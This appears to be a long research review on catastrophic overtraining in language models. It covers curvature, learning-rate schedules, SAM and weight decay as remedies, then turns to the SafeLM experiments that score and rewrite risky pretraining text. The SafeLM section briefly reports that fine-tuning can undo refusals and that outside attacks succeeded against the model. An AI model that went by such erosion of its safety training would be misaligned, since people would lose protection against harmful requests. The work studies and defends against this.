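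They saw no such decline in OLMo-2-7B up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,500 at the turning point of OLMo-1B. If this ratio determines when the decline begins, the larger model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point, but these experiments do not establish that it does. The team also fine-tuned Amber, another 7-billion-parameter model, at checkpoints up to 1.3 trillion tokens. They plot the results but do not discuss them, and every decline they list for a public model comes from OLMo-1B.

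### Adding noise to small models

Comparing checkpoints from one run also makes it hard to isolate the effect of longer pretraining, because developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on. A later checkpoint has therefore seen more text and trained at a lower rate, and either difference could make it harder to fine-tune.

To separate the two, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They used a separate run for each length of training, and the learning rate fell to zero by the end of each run. The main results come from the 30-million-parameter model, whose longest run reached more than 4,000 tokens per parameter. These models are too small for most standard tests, so the researchers measured perplexity on held-out web text to gauge what each model had retained.

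They first added random noise to the weights:

θ̃ = θ + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, γ²Σ)

Here θ denotes the trained weights, γ sets the strength of the noise, and Σ scales the noise to the size of each layer's weights before pretraining. A given γ therefore adds the same amount of noise in every run. At each γ, the noise raised perplexity more in models that were pretrained longer.

With more pretraining, the noisy model gets worse overall when this damage grows by more than the base model improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that successive doublings of the training data lower the base model's perplexity from 30 to 27, 25 and 24, while the damage from noise grows from 1 to 2, 3 and 6. The noisy model's perplexity is then 31, 29, 28 and 30, so it improves twice before the last doubling makes it worse. The researchers found this U-shape in their models, and with stronger noise, perplexity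 began to rise after less pretraining.

Noise does more damage where the loss curves upward more steeply around the trained weights, a property called *sharpness*. If the loss were exactly quadratic, independent noise with standard deviation λ in every weight would raise it on average by

½ λ² Tr(H)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and Tr(H), its trace, measures the total curvature. This formula matched the measured loss only for small changes. For stronger noise, and further along the path from the pretrained weights to the fine-tuned ones, the true loss was well above the quadratic estimate. Sharpness at the starting point is therefore only part of the explanation.

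### From noise to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning moves the weights in particular directions rather than at random, so it might not behave like noise. To compare models fairly, the researchers first used the same learning rate for all of them. The distance the weights moved during fine-tuning was roughly proportional to this rate and did not depend on the length of pretraining, so using the same rate moved each model's weights by about the same amount.

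Fine-tuning produced results similar to those with noise. On tasks including school mathematics, Python code and questions about social situations, fine-tuning raised web-text perplexity more the longer the model had been pretrained. At high enough learning rates, the fine-tuned model's web-text perplexity eventually rose as pretraining got longer. Perplexity on the new task sometimes fell and then rose too.

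A real developer would choose the learning rate that works best for each model. In the quadratic approximation, the damage is proportional to the curvature times the square of the distance moved, so halving the learning rate would cancel a fourfold rise in curvature. But a lower rate may also prevent the model from learning the new task well. Springer and colleagues describe three possibilities, depending on how the best rate for the new task changes as pretraining gets longer:

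- If the best rate stays the same, both the new task and the old abilities eventually get worse.
- If it falls slowly, the new task can keep improving while the old abilities get worse.
- If it falls quickly, both can keep improving.

The researchers then tuned the learning rate for the new task on each of six datasets. Web-text perplexity eventually rose with longer pretraining on four of them: mathematics, code, film reviews and RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. New-task perplexity eventually rose on RTE and on TREC, which sorts questions by type. Neither measure rose on the sixth dataset, which contains questions about social situations.

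TREC fits none of the three cases, because performance worsened on the new task but not on the general measure. A developer also cannot use the scheme to predict how the best learning rate will change. The scheme does explain why two groups could fine-tune the same checkpoints and disagree about whether overtraining occurs, if one group used lower learning rates than the other.

### A linear model of sensitivity

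The theory explains how learning more can make a network more fragile. It concerns a two-layer network whose output is W₁W₂x, where W₁ and W₂ are d × d weight matrices. Pretraining teaches the network a linear map with d independent features of decreasing strength, σ₁ > σ₂ > ... > σ_d. When the weights start very small, the network learns these features almost one at a time, beginning with the strongest. After it has learned n of them, its pretraining loss is the sum of the squared strengths of the remaining features.

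Now add noise with variance γ² to every weight. A learned feature of strength σ has a weight of √σ in each layer, which passes on the noise from the other layer. The average loss becomes

L_noisy(n) = Σ_{i>n} σ_i² + 2dγ² Σ_{i≤n} σ_i + constant

Learning feature n removes σ_n² from the first sum and adds 2dγ²σ_n to the second, so it changes the noisy loss by

(2dγ² − σ_n) σ_n

The benefit of learning a feature grows with the square of its strength, but the harm grows only in proportion to its strength. Only strong features are therefore worth learning despite the noise.

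Take d = 10 and γ = 0.2, so that 2dγ² = 0.8. Let the first four features have strengths 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, and the other six have strengths below 0.5.

| Feature strength | Change in loss without noise | Added cost of noise | Change in noisy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −9 | 2.4 | −6.6 |
| 2 | −4 | 1.6 | −2.4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.4 | +0.15 |

The fourth feature is the first one that raises the noisy loss when the network learns it. By the researchers' lower bound, the loss rises by at least 0.15, and it rises by exactly 0.15 if the network has learned the first features perfectly and the others not at all. Every later feature is weaker than 0.8 and also raises the loss. With γ = 0.3, the threshold would be 1.8, and learning the third feature would already raise the loss. This matches the small language models, where the loss started rising earlier under stronger noise.

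The theory assumes that the fine-tuning task uses the same features as pretraining, but at different strengths. Fine-tuning moves each feature the network has already learned to the strength the new task needs, and leaves unlearned features at zero. Suppose a feature has strength 0.5 in the pretraining task and 1.5 in the new task. If the network learned the feature during pretraining, fine-tuning moves it to 1.5, which leaves a pretraining error of (1.5 − 0.5)² = 1. If pretraining had stopped before the network learned the feature, the error would have been only 0.5² = 0.25. The damage comes from features that fine-tuning changes, whereas in the linear account of feature distortion it also involved features left unchanged.

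In this calculation, learning a feature harms the fine-tuned model only if the new task needs it more than twice as strongly as pretraining did. The formal proof requires a factor of more than four for all the later features, which leaves room for sampling error. Springer and colleagues call the decline "inevitable" without regularization, but this applies only to new tasks that need features this much more strongly than pretraining did. If the new task does not use a feature, fine-tuning sets it to zero, and the error is the same as if the network had never learned it.

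The linear theory also does not explain the lower AlpacaEval scores. Without a penalty, the network fits the new task perfectly in every feature it has already learned and not at all in the rest. Longer pretraining therefore always improves performance on the new task in the theory, but it eventually worsened OLMo-1B's performance.

### What regularization buys and costs

Regularization, here a penalty of strength λ on moving away from the pretrained network, gives a mixture of old and new, as in the linear theory of CLIP fine-tuning. Each feature ends near

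(σ_ft + λσ_pre) / (1 + λ)

where σ_pre is the strength of a feature after pretraining and σ_ft is the strength that the new task needs. In the example, λ = 1 moves the feature from 0.5 to 1.0 instead of 1.5. The pretraining error falls from 1 to 0.25, the same as if the network had never learned the feature, so the extra pretraining no longer does harm. In exchange, the error on the new task rises from 0 to 0.25.

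More generally, learning a feature raises the pretraining loss after fine-tuning only if the new task needs it more than 2 + λ times as strongly as before. A larger penalty can therefore delay the turning point, but it always makes the fit to the new task worse. (The formal theorem has the inequality for the turning point reversed, but its proof supports a delay.)

Lower learning rates involved a similar trade-off in the small language models. The lowest rate could postpone the rise in web-text perplexity, but it gave worse results on the new task. Springer and colleagues did not test a penalty on language models or try replaying old data, probing before fine-tuning or averaging weights, all of which they suggest for later work.

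### Does sensitivity grow in larger models?

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, ran a similar version of the noise experiment on much larger models. They added noise to the weights of five public models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and measured how much the models' predictions changed. They used this change to estimate sharpness because calculating the second derivatives directly would have taken too much compute. Later checkpoints were more sensitive, so progressive sensitivity to noise is not confined to tiny models.

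In SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, sensitivity stayed flat while the developers kept the pretraining learning rate constant, then rose steeply when they lowered it. Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned checkpoints from several models for a fixed number of steps, and found that forgetting at high fine-tuning learning rates grew with the length of pretraining. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting jumped at the same point as sensitivity. They therefore attribute overtraining mainly to the pretraining schedule, which *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also investigates.

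The final learning rate alone probably doesn't explain progressive sensitivity, because it was zero in all the controlled runs by Springer and colleagues, and models from longer runs were still more sensitive. But progressive sensitivity may depend on more than the number of tokens, contrary to what the original account implied. Rofin and colleagues ran most of their fine-tuning experiments on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They mainly measured forgetting as the drop from the base model's score, which can grow even while the fine-tuned model improves.

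Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied another kind of fragility. They made two copies of a model, slightly changed the weights of one, and trained both on the same data in the same order. They then measured the *loss barrier*, which is the largest rise in loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights, relative to the losses at its ends. A high barrier means the small change led the two copies to different solutions.

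When the researchers fine-tuned OLMo checkpoints on school mathematics, longer pretraining could raise the barrier. They also fine-tuned three checkpoints of MultiBERT, an older text model, on five language tasks. The checkpoint with the longest pretraining had the highest barriers on two tasks, but the barriers followed no consistent trend across all five. In small image networks, longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable. MultiBERT's pretraining also repeated its data about 100 times, which may have affected its results in a way that would not apply to OLMo.

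These results are consistent with the idea that longer pretraining can make a model's weights easier to disturb, but they do not show that the model loses ability, because two copies can reach different solutions that work equally well.

### Does the finished model get worse?

Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, repeated the OLMo-1B experiment with Anthropic-HH and TULU. They also found a decline with ordinary fine-tuning, and a smaller one when they shifted gradually from the pretraining data to the new data. This makes an error in the original fine-tuning experiments unlikely. But both studies used checkpoints from the same public run, so that run may still be unusual.

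Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) provide more informative evidence on that point in *EvoLM*, which uses separate pretraining runs. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 to 320 billion tokens and let the learning rate decay fully in each run. They argue that unfinished checkpoints are poor substitutes for finished models, since part of their weakness may come from a learning rate that has not fully decayed. They then trained every model on 50 billion more tokens, mostly mathematics, and fine-tuned it on 100,000 mathematics problems. Some models also went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers.

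Accuracy on mathematics levelled off but did not fall. The table gives percentage accuracy on other kinds of reasoning, such as code, logic and reading tables, after fine-tuning alone and after fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

| Pretraining tokens | Single answer | Majority of 16 answers | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 25.4 / 27.5 | 24.6 / 31.0 | 55.7 / 65.3 |
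| 160 billion | 23.8 / 28.2 | 25.6 / 31.6 | 55.3 / 64.9 |
| 320 billion | 25.3 / 28.3 | 24.8 / 29.9 | 54.4 / 62.6 |

Doubling the pretraining from 160 to 320 billion tokens lowered the results based on 16 answers by 0.8 to 2.3 points, but single-answer accuracy rose slightly. Qi and colleagues interpret the drops as possible harm from overtraining. Because each length had only one pretraining run and the differences were small, the results are better evidence that extra pretraining stops helping than that it does harm.

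*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports a similarly mild pattern for checkpoints fine-tuned on Anthropic-HH. With longer pretraining, loss on held-out examples from that dataset kept falling, while loss on a different chat dataset levelled off or rose slightly. In direct comparisons of answers, late checkpoints beat the final one about half the time, so the last part of pretraining neither improved the chat model nor made it noticeably worse.

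Individual checkpoints can nevertheless differ a lot. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), researchers took two checkpoints from one pretraining run, fine-tuned both on mathematics, and tested them on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The checkpoint with 4.5 trillion tokens of pretraining scored 36.3%, and the one with 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. The comparison does not show a steady decline, because the researchers had picked the earlier checkpoint for generalizing well on simple tests. But the gap between these nearby checkpoints is more than twice the gap between the two OLMo-1B checkpoints, so it is risky to infer a trend from a single pair.

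Even where extra pretraining does some harm, a small model with long pretraining may still be the best choice for a given computing budget. Roberts and colleagues, whose models all had fewer than a billion parameters, found that their advice to train far beyond 20 tokens per parameter still held after fine-tuning, though they agree that such models are harder to fine-tune. Qi and colleagues compared a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 320 billion tokens with a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 80 billion. The two took about the same computing power to train. After fine-tuning, the smaller model answered 14.1% of the mathematics problems correctly on a single attempt and the larger one 11.3%. On the other kinds of reasoning they were nearly equal, at 25.3% and 24.8%, and the smaller model needs about a quarter of the computing power to run.

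## Pretraining choices that reduce later forgetting

Developers cannot easily give up long pretraining, but they can change how it is done. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Watts, Li, Goyal, Springer and Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon asked whether some pretraining methods give a better model after fine-tuning even if they make the base model slightly worse. They found that a modified optimizer, higher learning rates and a shorter period of lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining all reduced forgetting.

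### Forgetting as distance and curvature

Let θ be the pretrained weights, Δ the change that fine-tuning makes to them, and L the pretraining loss. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)ᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. After long pretraining the gradient ∇L(θ) is small, so the middle term nearly vanishes. Write κ = ΔᵀHΔ / ‖Δ‖² for the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning. Then

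forgetting = L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) ≈ ½ ‖Δ‖² κ

If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance of 0.1 and the curvature is 20, the pretraining loss rises by ½ × 0.01 × 20 = 0.1. With a curvature of 4 it rises by only 0.02.

Only the curvature along Δ affects the result, and nobody knows during pretraining which direction later fine-tuning will take. A method that lowers the average curvature could still leave high curvature in that direction.

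The quadratic approximation fails if the gradient is still large, or if the weights move so far that the curvature changes. Watts and colleagues compared it with the measured loss in models fine-tuned on code and found it accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates, but less accurate at higher rates and after longer pretraining. It usually overestimated the loss, so they treat it as a rough upper bound. Springer and colleagues had found the opposite in their small models, where the true loss rose well above the approximation. The approximation is therefore a reason to try flatter models, but it does not guarantee a limit on the damage.

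### Two ways to limit curvature

*Sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

min_θ max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} L(θ + ε)

Here ρ is the radius of the neighbourhood. Finding the worst point exactly would take too long, so each training step approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current weights θ.
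2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Return to θ and update it with the gradient from step 3.

Suppose one minimum has a curvature of 20 in every direction and another has a curvature of 4, and the sharper one has a loss 0.01 lower. With ρ = 0.05, the worst loss nearby is ½ × 20 × 0.05² = 0.025 above the sharp minimum and 0.005 above the flat one. The flat minimum's worst-case loss is therefore 0.01 lower, which makes it the better solution under SAM. SAM computes a second gradient at every step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

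A high learning rate can limit curvature at no extra cost. Take a valley with loss ½hx², where h is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to

x − ηhx = (1 − ηh)x

With a learning rate η = 0.1 and curvature h = 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, and the weights settle. With h = 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5, and the weights diverge. Training can settle only where the curvature is below 2/η, which is 20 here. Cohen, Kaur, Kolter and colleagues reported in 2021 that the largest curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches this limit and then hovers there, a state they call the *edge of stability*.

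Lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, known as *decay* or *annealing*, therefore raises the limit on curvature. Cutting the rate to a tenth raises the limit tenfold. But the argument is exact only for plain gradient descent on all the data at once. Rofin and colleagues point out that nobody has proved it for language models, which train on small batches with optimizers that adapt their step sizes.

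### Tests in small models

Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text. Some pretraining runs used only AdamW, the standard optimizer, and others combined it with SAM. They then fine-tuned the models on code, two collections of mathematics problems, general instructions and texts about music, trying many learning rates for each. The project took more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs.

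The researchers needed many fine-tuning runs because a low learning rate reduces forgetting simply by teaching the model less. For every run, they recorded the loss on both the new task and web text, then compared models that had learned the new task equally well. In the 60-million-parameter model with the longest pretraining, fine-tuning on code raised the loss on web text by about 0.5 after pretraining with AdamW and 0.1 after pretraining with SAM, or 80% less. Perplexity rose by 65% with AdamW and 11% with SAM. SAM helped least when models were fine-tuned on general instructions, probably because these most resemble the pretraining text.

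Slower training does not explain why the SAM models forgot less. They started with a similar or slightly worse pretraining loss, so they could have been at an earlier, less fragile stage of training. But when the researchers compared AdamW and SAM checkpoints with the same pretraining loss, the SAM models still forgot less. On code, music and one of the mathematics collections, AdamW models became more fragile as their pretraining loss fell to about 3.43, while SAM models kept improving over the same range.

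SAM's advantage also grew with the length of pretraining, though part of that trend may come from the learning rate. For each length, the researchers used the peak rate that gave the best AdamW base model. For the 60-million-parameter model, this rate fell from 0.001 in the shortest runs to 0.0003 in the longest. The comparison between optimizers is still fair because SAM used the same rates.

Changing the learning rate alone had similar effects. In the longest runs, a peak rate of 0.0003 gave the best base model, but higher rates consistently gave a better trade-off between learning code and forgetting web text. To test annealing, the researchers held the rate constant and then lowered it to a tenth of its peak. Annealing over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but annealing over the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best trade-off after fine-tuning.

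Measurements in the 60-million-parameter models support the curvature explanation. Both SAM and higher peak learning rates lowered the curvature along the fine-tuning path, though the team measured this at only one fine-tuning learning rate. Models pretrained either way also withstood random noise in their weights better.

SAM also reduced the damage from *quantization*, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model needs fewer computing resources to run. For models pretrained on 24 billion tokens, going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by 0.14 with AdamW and by 0.08 with SAM. At the longest pretraining lengths, the damage was two to three times smaller with SAM. Quantization involves no new learning, so the smaller damage can't be explained by the model having learned less.

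### A larger test, and what it cost

To reduce the extra computation SAM requires, Watts and colleagues tried using it only in the last 10% of pretraining, while the learning rate was falling. This kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the computation instead of 100%.

They then tested the idea on OLMo-2-1B, a public model with about a billion parameters, pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. They gave it 50 billion more tokens of *mid-training*, a late stage on selected data with a falling learning rate, once with AdamW and once with SAM. SAM doubles the compute for this stage, which adds only about 1% to the total. The SAM base model averaged 42.9% on ten standard tests, compared with 43.2% for the AdamW base model.

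The researchers fine-tuned both models on four datasets, matched them by their loss on the new task and measured how far the test average fell. SAM reduced the fall by 31% for MetaMath (a set of mathematics problems), 22% for a second mathematics set and 35% for general instructions. For the music texts, the paper's conclusion reports no improvement. The ten tests include school mathematics, which MetaMath teaches, so the average does not measure forgetting alone.

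After 4-bit quantization, the SAM model lost 40% less than the AdamW model when both losses are measured from 43.2%. Most of this advantage comes from GSM8K, a school mathematics test, which the table separates from the other nine tests.

| Percentage correct | AdamW: before | AdamW: 4-bit | SAM: before | SAM: 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tests | 43.2 | 38.9 | 42.9 | 40.6 |
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
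| Average of the other nine | 43.1 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 41.2 |

On the other nine tests, the same calculation gives a reduction of about 17%. GSM8K may be the most sensitive test because solving a mathematics problem takes a chain of steps, any of which can fail. But the result depends heavily on this one test, and each optimizer had only a single mid-training run, so it needs repeating.

Other researchers are trying to reduce the computation SAM needs. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) at the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi adapt it to Muon, a newer optimizer for language models. They reuse the previous step's gradient to choose the uphill direction, so a run of T steps needs T + 1 gradient computations instead of 2T. They tested forgetting and quantization only in very small models, such as one with 70 million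 parameters.

### Pretraining without learning-rate decay

If a falling learning rate makes a model fragile, a developer could leave the decay out. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, at the Swiss university EPFL, attributed overtraining to this decay in their April 2026 study, though they say their evidence does not prove causation.

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by researchers at Tohoku University and the company SB Intuitions, compares a constant pretraining learning rate with six schedules that lower it. The researchers pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, then instruction-tuned each at the fine-tuning learning rate that worked best for it. Before instruction tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model pretrained without decay scored 0.8 points below the best model pretrained with decay on standard tests, but after tuning it scored 1.1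 points above the best model pretrained with decay. For the smaller model, a deficit of 1.7 points became a lead of 0.3. When the researchers pretrained the smaller model on 2 trillion tokens, the lead after tuning was 0.7 points.

These gains are small, but each is measured against the best of six alternatives to the constant rate. In the 1-billion-parameter model, curvature was two to three times higher with decay. Schedules that produced lower curvature tended to give better results after tuning, though this correlation (−0.71) comes from only a few models. The final scores combine instruction following with general knowledge and truthfulness, so they do not show how much of the gain came from less forgetting.

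The learning rate has the opposite effect during fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models, each with about a billion parameters, until they reached the same training loss. Higher fine-tuning rates caused more forgetting and rotated the models' internal representations further from the originals. The researchers argue that doubling a step doubles the rotation but less than doubles the reduction in loss, so large steps cause more total rotation by the time the model has learned the task. They recommend the lowest fine-tuning rate that still gives good results on the new task, but they did not study performance on new examples of that task.

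### Mixing the old loss with the new

Patil and colleagues, at the Mila institute in Montreal, leave pretraining alone and change the start of fine-tuning. Their *loss smoothing* minimises

(1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × fine-tuning loss

and raises α steadily from 0 to 1. If the transition takes 1,000 steps, the pretraining loss still has a weight of 75% at step 250 and disappears at step 1,000.

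In July 2026 experiments on OLMo-1B, Carnegie Mellon researchers found that changing how fine-tuning begins lessened the decline after long pretraining. With one of the two instruction datasets, the checkpoint with the most pretraining even gave the best result. Keeping a constant share of pretraining text in the fine-tuning mix also helped. The same fragile checkpoint can therefore do well or badly depending on how fine-tuning begins, so the curvature of the base model alone does not determine the outcome.

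Patil and colleagues also tested *elastic weight consolidation*, which penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for the old task. In image experiments it was much less effective than loss smoothing. They suspect that the penalty describes the old loss well only near the starting weights, a weakness the curvature formula also has. Watts and colleagues found the penalty more useful in combination with SAM. When they fine-tuned with the penalty, SAM models had a better trade-off than AdamW models.

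Loss smoothing requires pretraining data, or a substitute, and extra computation early in fine-tuning. Many people who fine-tune a downloaded model do not have its pretraining data. A base model that its developer has already made flatter would help them without extra work.

Some forgetting may also have a more specific cause than general curvature. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces it to the output weights of words that rarely occur in the fine-tuning data. Training keeps pushing down the scores of these words. The gradients are tiny, but the Adam optimizer rescales them into steps of normal size. Weakening this rescaling for the affected weights removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven settings, without using old data or harming the new task. The two accounts are compatible, because a few sensitive weights could produce much of the curvature along a fine-tuning path. If this fix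 works widely, it would be far cheaper than changing pretraining.

### Weight decay and the meanings of "plasticity"

*Weight decay* shrinks every weight at each training step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a constant λ. Most developers set λ to 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight that received no other updates would halve in about 23,000 steps with λ = 0.1 and in about 2,300 steps with λ = 1.

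In February 2026, researchers at the Broad Institute, the University of Tübingen and Harvard reported that the usual weight decay (λ = 0.1) is too low for models that will be fine-tuned. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. With 20 tokens of pretraining per parameter, λ = 1 gave the best results on reasoning tasks for every model. A λ well above 0.1 also produced the best base models, so raising it did them little or no harm.

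With longer pretraining, the λ that gave the lowest pretraining loss no longer gave the best results after fine-tuning. At 140 tokens per parameter, a 1-billion-parameter model had its lowest pretraining loss (2.609) with λ = 0.1. Raising λ to 0.3 increased the loss to 2.621, and λ = 1 increased it to 2.706, but both models did better after fine-tuning than the λ = 0.1 model, and the λ = 0.3 model did best. The researchers warn that in very large models with much longer pretraining, the harm to the base model may outweigh the benefit.

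Higher weight decay made information in the model's internal representations easier to extract with a linear probe, simplified its attention matrices and reduced overfitting to the training text. The researchers use these effects, rather than curvature, to explain the result.

Han and colleagues use "plasticity" to mean how well a model performs a new task after fine-tuning on it. They did not measure whether the model kept its old abilities, and they note that learning new things often comes with forgetting old ones. One of their twelve tasks was safety training, but they tested how well models learned it, not whether flatter models keep their refusals through later fine-tuning.

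Rofin and colleagues use "plasticity" to mean a readiness to learn new features and lose old ones, and by that definition long pretraining makes a model more plastic. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, define it as the ability to learn efficiently from new data, and find that long training eventually makes a model less plastic. Both findings can be true, because a model may forget English quickly and still be slow to learn Vietnamese.

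In a study published in June 2026, researchers at the company Zyphra trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens each time, for up to 48 rounds. After each round, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. At first, training on more languages helped the larger models. Eventually every model, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. The changes were small. The largest model's score improved by at most just over 1.5% before worsening.

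Larger models took longer to reach the turning point. The researchers fitted

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters, leaving out the word embeddings, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before learning slows. Doubling the size of a model delays the turning point by a factor of about 1.8, so tokens per parameter at that point fall slightly as models grow. The formula predicts a turning point at 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion parameters and 9 trillion for 7 billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that the first figure is close to where OLMo-1B began to get worse after fine-tuning. The match is weak evidence for a common cause, because it extrapolates from much smaller models and compares two different measures.

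The slowdown appeared both when training switched abruptly between languages and when the researchers mixed all eight together, though they tested mixing only on models of up to 27 million parameters. Learning-rate decay cannot explain the slowdown, because they kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up in every block. Removing decay may therefore reduce forgetting without preventing slower learning after very long training.

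The table compares the remedies by what the researchers measured and the largest model in which they tested them.

| Remedy | Tested by | Main measure | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM throughout pretraining | Watts and colleagues | Rise in pretraining loss | 150 million |
| SAM in mid-training only | Watts and colleagues | Fall in standard test scores | 1 billion |
| Higher peak learning rate | Watts and colleagues | Rise in pretraining loss | 60 million |
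| No learning-rate decay | Tohoku and SB Intuitions | Test scores after instruction tuning | 8 billion |
| Higher weight decay | Han and colleagues | Performance on the new task | 4 billion |
| Loss smoothing | Patil and colleagues | Instruction following and standard tests | 1 billion |

The studies of SAM, learning-rate decay and weight decay all found settings that made the base model worse and the fine-tuned model better. A developer who chooses pretraining settings by the base model's loss alone would reject those settings. The developer could instead pretrain a small trial model with each candidate setting and fine-tune it before choosing one for a large run. But the best weight decay changed with the length of pretraining, so a short trial could still lead the developer to choose the wrong value.

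## Building safety into pretraining data: the SafeLM experiments

Maini and colleagues changed the pretraining data itself, rather than the optimizer, learning rate or weight decay. They wanted a model to learn about harmful subjects in a safe form from the start, before any safety training. Their premise is that "alignment is not unlearning". A safety-trained model refuses harmful requests but keeps the ability to answer them, and later training can make it answer again. Fine-tuned models also keep many useful abilities that they seem to have lost, but in this case developers want the ability removed.

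The resulting SafeLM models have 1.7 billion parameters. After benign fine-tuning on school mathematics, the best version complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model pretrained on ordinary web text. Part of this difference depends on a special method of generating text. SafeLM did badly when outside researchers attacked it.

### Scoring web text

The first step was to find the risky text. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, scored about 10,000 pieces of web text from 0 to 5. The score depends on the worst thing in the text, so several mild problems do not add up to a serious one.

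| Score | Examples of what earns it |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsuitable for any reader |
| 1 | Mild swearing, references to alcohol |
| 2 | Minor insults, casual medical or financial advice |
| 3 | Stereotypes, moderate violence, brief mentions of self-harm |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, encouragement of self-harm |
| 5 | Threats, hate speech, instructions for illegal acts |

For the full pretraining data, the researchers used two cheaper scorers and kept the higher score. One was Qwen 2.5 7B, an open language model given the same scoring instructions. The other was a 137-million-parameter classifier trained on the GPT-4o-mini scores. They also trained and released a larger classifier. They trained its new head before the rest of the network, citing the 2022 work on feature distortion.

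On held-out text, the two scorers together flagged 95% of the passages that GPT-4o-mini had scored at least 1. Llama Guard, a common safety filter, flagged 10% of them, and a profanity checker flagged 3%. The pair was less reliable at judging severity, giving a score of 3 or more to only 75% of the passages whose true score was that high. Many of the others probably still scored 1 or 2, so the pipeline would have treated them as mildly risky rather than safe.

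Catching so much also produces many false alarms. One of the language models the team tried gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses because it jokingly described the sun as a ball of fire that sends out radiation. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used the released classifier to score 1.15 trillion tokens from another collection, then audited the results. Of 975 documents with the top score, 2.7% deserved it and 61% were harmless. Typical false alarms were domain-name records, chemical safety sheets and source code. Of the documents scored 4, 98% received a lower score on review.

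The audit examined one classifier on a broader collection of text than SafeLM used, so SafeLM's error rate may differ. In rewriting, a false alarm does little harm beyond wasting computation. False alarms matter more in tagging, because tags on harmless text teach the model the wrong association.

The classifier is also weaker outside web text. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the classifier on answers written by language models. It caught 70% of the unsafe ones, while Qwen3Guard, a newer safety model of similar size, caught 91%.

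### Rewriting the risky text

Deleting all risky text would also delete facts about history, medicine and crime. Maini and colleagues therefore had Llama 3.1 8B, another open model, rewrite the passages that scored 1 to 3. The rewrites were meant for schoolchildren and took formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a talk between parent and child. Each one had to keep the original ideas and explain why the sensitive ones were sensitive, and every sentence had to be safe to quote alone.

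One web page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the racism behind it. Early instructions had asked only for a summary with a disclaimer, and the results left out important details. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked much better. The rewritten collection, SafeWeb, contains about 100 billion tokens.

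For passages with scores of 4 and 5, the rewriting model instead wrote dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request based on the passage and an assistant politely declines, explains the problem and sometimes suggests an alternative. To add variety, the researchers replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations. This collection is called RefuseWeb. Llama 3.1 then converted the dialogues into articles like those on an educational website or ethics blog, and these became the Moral Education dataset.

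SafeLM therefore learns about refusals before its own safety training, but from text written by Llama, which had already been through safety training. Some of the benefit may come from passing on Llama's behaviour. A developer without such a model would need another source of careful rewrites.

Maini and colleagues also propose that anyone who releases a pretraining dataset should publish a safety report card. It would show the distribution of scores and how often phrases from 14 categories of harm occur. Rewriting greatly lowered these counts, but they are crude. The list of self-harm phrases includes "suicide hotline", for example, so a page that offers help would count as harmful.

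### Tags and SafeBeam

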